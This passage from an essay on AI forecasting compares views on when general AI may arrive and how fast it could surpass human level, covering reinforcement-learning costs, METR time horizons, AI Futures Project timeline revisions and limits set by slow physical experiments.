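Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple, general tool that outperforms people, like sorting algorithms and linear regression. Most software combines such tools in complicated ways to solve problems, and he expected that general AI would have to as well. He had estimated from past progress, averaged over all fields, that human-level AI might take centuries.

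Language models have since given each of them some support. One kind of network, trained mainly to predict text, learned law, programming and translation, and "centuries" now looks far too long. But these models got their breadth from accumulated human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did without, and several companies' models are close in ability. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes most gains in training efficiency to many small changes that add up, much as Hanson would expect.

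### Forecasters who wait for a missing ability

Patel and Karpathy think general AI will come late because models don't learn on the job. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does. In December he expected companies to announce some form of continual learning in 2026, but thought it might take another five to ten years to reach human level. In October 2025 Karpathy estimated that general AI was about a decade away. He thought models lacked several abilities, including continual learning and reliable use of a computer.

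Patel thinks copies of a model that learns on the job could work throughout the economy and pool what they learned, so the model might soon become superintelligent even if its developers never improved its algorithms again. Karpathy, by contrast, expects that AI, like computers, will contribute to the economy's existing growth of about 2 per cent a year without speeding it up.

Both men gave these estimates before the mathematical proofs of 2026. The proofs are only indirect evidence against the estimates, because a model can prove a theorem without remembering last month's work. But if AI research doesn't require that kind of memory either, companies could automate it long before they had an AI that could replace an ordinary employee.

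Byrnes expects general AI to arrive later and then improve much faster. He thinks it will come from a new learning method, closer to the brain's, and that people will do most of the work of inventing it. In mid-2026 he guessed that this would take 5 to 25 years, but said it could take less or more. In the first part of "Foom & Doom" (2025), he guessed that once such a method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, or at most a year for a team of 30.

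His reason is that one fairly simple learning method seems to produce most human abilities, including physics and programming, which evolution never prepared people for. A program that used this method would mainly need training and scale. This is close to Yudkowsky's position in the 2017 exchange. Nobody has built the method, so the figure of 30 person-years can't yet be checked.

### The price of reinforcement learning

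Ord thinks the cost of RL will slow progress. In October 2025 he estimated that RL computation must grow about a millionfold to improve a model as much as each hundredfold increase in pretraining did, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He thought developers had already increased RL computation by about that much, but from such a small base that the total cost of training had at most doubled.

Increasing RL stops being cheap once it costs as much as pretraining. Ten times as much RL then makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive, and another millionfold increase makes it about a million times as expensive. Ord calculated that, for Grok 4, such an increase would require xAI to replace every chip in its data centre with five new data centres and use five years of the world's electricity. He concluded that timelines should be longer but gave no date.

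Genewein and colleagues, however, estimate that effective computation grows about tenfold a year, from better chips (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). If all of that growth applied to RL, a millionfold increase would take six years, while a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take two. Ord's figures therefore imply a delay of some years rather than a halt, if spending keeps growing.

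Ord also expected developers to rely more on long reasoning at the time of use, which raises the cost of every answer. Early reasoning models wrote about 30 times as much per answer. But Genewein and colleagues cite measurements showing that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. At those rates, falling prices would offset a thirtyfold increase in one to two years.

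Programming is a good place to look for the slowdown, because tests provide a clear reward. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours an expert would need, that the model completes about half the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having thought that much more RL might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Progress was about 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, but there was no very large jump.

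Progress then sped up. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours because its tests include few tasks that long. Time horizons don't show how much of the gain came from RL and how much from pretraining, so Ord may be right about how much compute RL needs and still have overestimated the delay.

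### Extrapolating from current systems

The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, makes its forecasts by extending trends measured in current systems. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI automates all programming and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The group has since moved its dates both later and earlier.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it predicted less help from partly automated research. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's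 median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons were growing faster. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had moved slightly earlier again, and added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

The largest revision came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, as the group urges them to. They define such a researcher as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all office work before 2028.

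Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent.

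These forecasts assume that current kinds of AI systems can become better researchers than people. One method linearly extrapolates the recent growth in "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, and gives a date of July or September 2027. The group's fuller model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, typically implies that AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. On the TASTE test, however, newer models did no better than chance.

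That test is small, and the fuller model infers taste from the pace of progress without measuring it directly. Both findings could be true if Anthropic's speed-up came mostly from faster programming. In that case taste might improve more slowly than the straight line implies, and 2027 would be too early.

### Four routes past human level

*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay published by the DeepMind Institute on 19 November, describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling up models and data, a shift to a new kind of AI, better coordination among many agents, and AI that improves AI. The longer report defines superintelligence as ability beyond that of large human organisations. It says that developers can pursue all four routes at once and that progress on one may help the others.

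In the report, Genewein and colleagues call the possible ceiling an "abstraction barrier". Systems that learn mainly from human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data, and removing this barrier may require interactive learning and RL. But they do not think the barrier would prevent superintelligence. Millions of copies of a human-level system, each running much faster than a person, might outperform any organisation even if no single copy was better than an expert.

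How well this works depends on what each copy adds to the others. Human organisations benefit from specialists who know different things, but copies start out identical. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of similar language models gains beyond doing more work in parallel. If the models make the same mistakes, as those that ranked scientific experiments seemed to, a larger group will probably repeat them.

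AI that improves AI makes the speed after human level hardest to predict. If ability x grows at a rate kx, it doubles at regular intervals. If better AI also makes research more productive, the rate might be kx², which gives

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − k x₀ t)

If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, so the formula reaches infinity after two years. No physical process does that, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow improvement well before then. These include the difficulty of evaluating a system that is better than its judges and the time that experiments take.

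### How much physical trials slow improvement

Silver and Sutton suggested that an AI that learns from physical trials can improve only as fast as the trials allow. If a project spends a share w of its time waiting for results, and AI does everything else s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

The shares below are invented, and s is 100.

| Project | Time spent waiting | Overall speed-up |
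|---|---|---|
| Proof that a computer checks | 1% | 50 times |
| Software | 5% | 17 times |
| Laboratory chemistry | 50% | 2 times |
| Long medical trial | 90% | 1.1 times |

Running trials in parallel helps when each one is short. A thousand robots can collect a thousand days of practice in a day, but finding out what a medicine does after a year takes at least a year, however many agents work on it. Better predictions could also reduce the number of trials, though current models predict experimental results too poorly to replace many trials.

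AI research is more like software development than medicine because its experiments run on computers. Those experiments still take time and scarce chips, as Genewein and colleagues point out, and large training runs last weeks or months. Better chips also require new factories. Waiting for real-world results, which Silver and Sutton describe as a brake on self-improvement, would therefore slow an agent such as their health assistant much more than an AI that designs its successor. AI might improve very quickly at programming, mathematics and its own design, but then need years to learn what can only be discovered in the physical world. In 2017, Yudkowsky asked Hanson's side to specify such slow-to-learn facts.

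### Four combinations

If human data limits how capable language models can become, but developers can add learning from experience to them, the arrival of general intelligence depends on how fast developers can find usable rewards and pay for reinforcement learning. Ord's cost figures matter most in this case. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 could still hold if AI research turns out to be mostly checkable. Afterwards, AI would improve beyond human level quickly in mathematics and software, and slowly in fields where a trial takes months.

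A ceiling would be a much larger obstacle if language models couldn't learn from experience. They would remain useful experts, but general AI would require a new method, which Byrnes guesses is 5 to 25 years away. Language models might shorten that time by speeding up the search. Once the method was found, AI could improve abruptly because companies would already own the chips, unless the new learner had to gather most of its experience in the physical world.

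Timelines are shortest if imitating human data puts no ceiling on ability and language models can also learn from experience. Pretraining and RL would then both keep raising ability, so progress would not necessarily pause at human level, and only computing capacity and slow experiments would limit its speed.

Finally, human data might not limit how capable language models become, but the models might still be unable to learn from their own work. They would surpass people wherever the records are good enough, but would start every job without experience from earlier ones. Patel's and Karpathy's later dates would be about right for an AI that can replace an employee. Research could accelerate years earlier, because a model that forgets each project can still help design the next model, which might be able to learn from its work.
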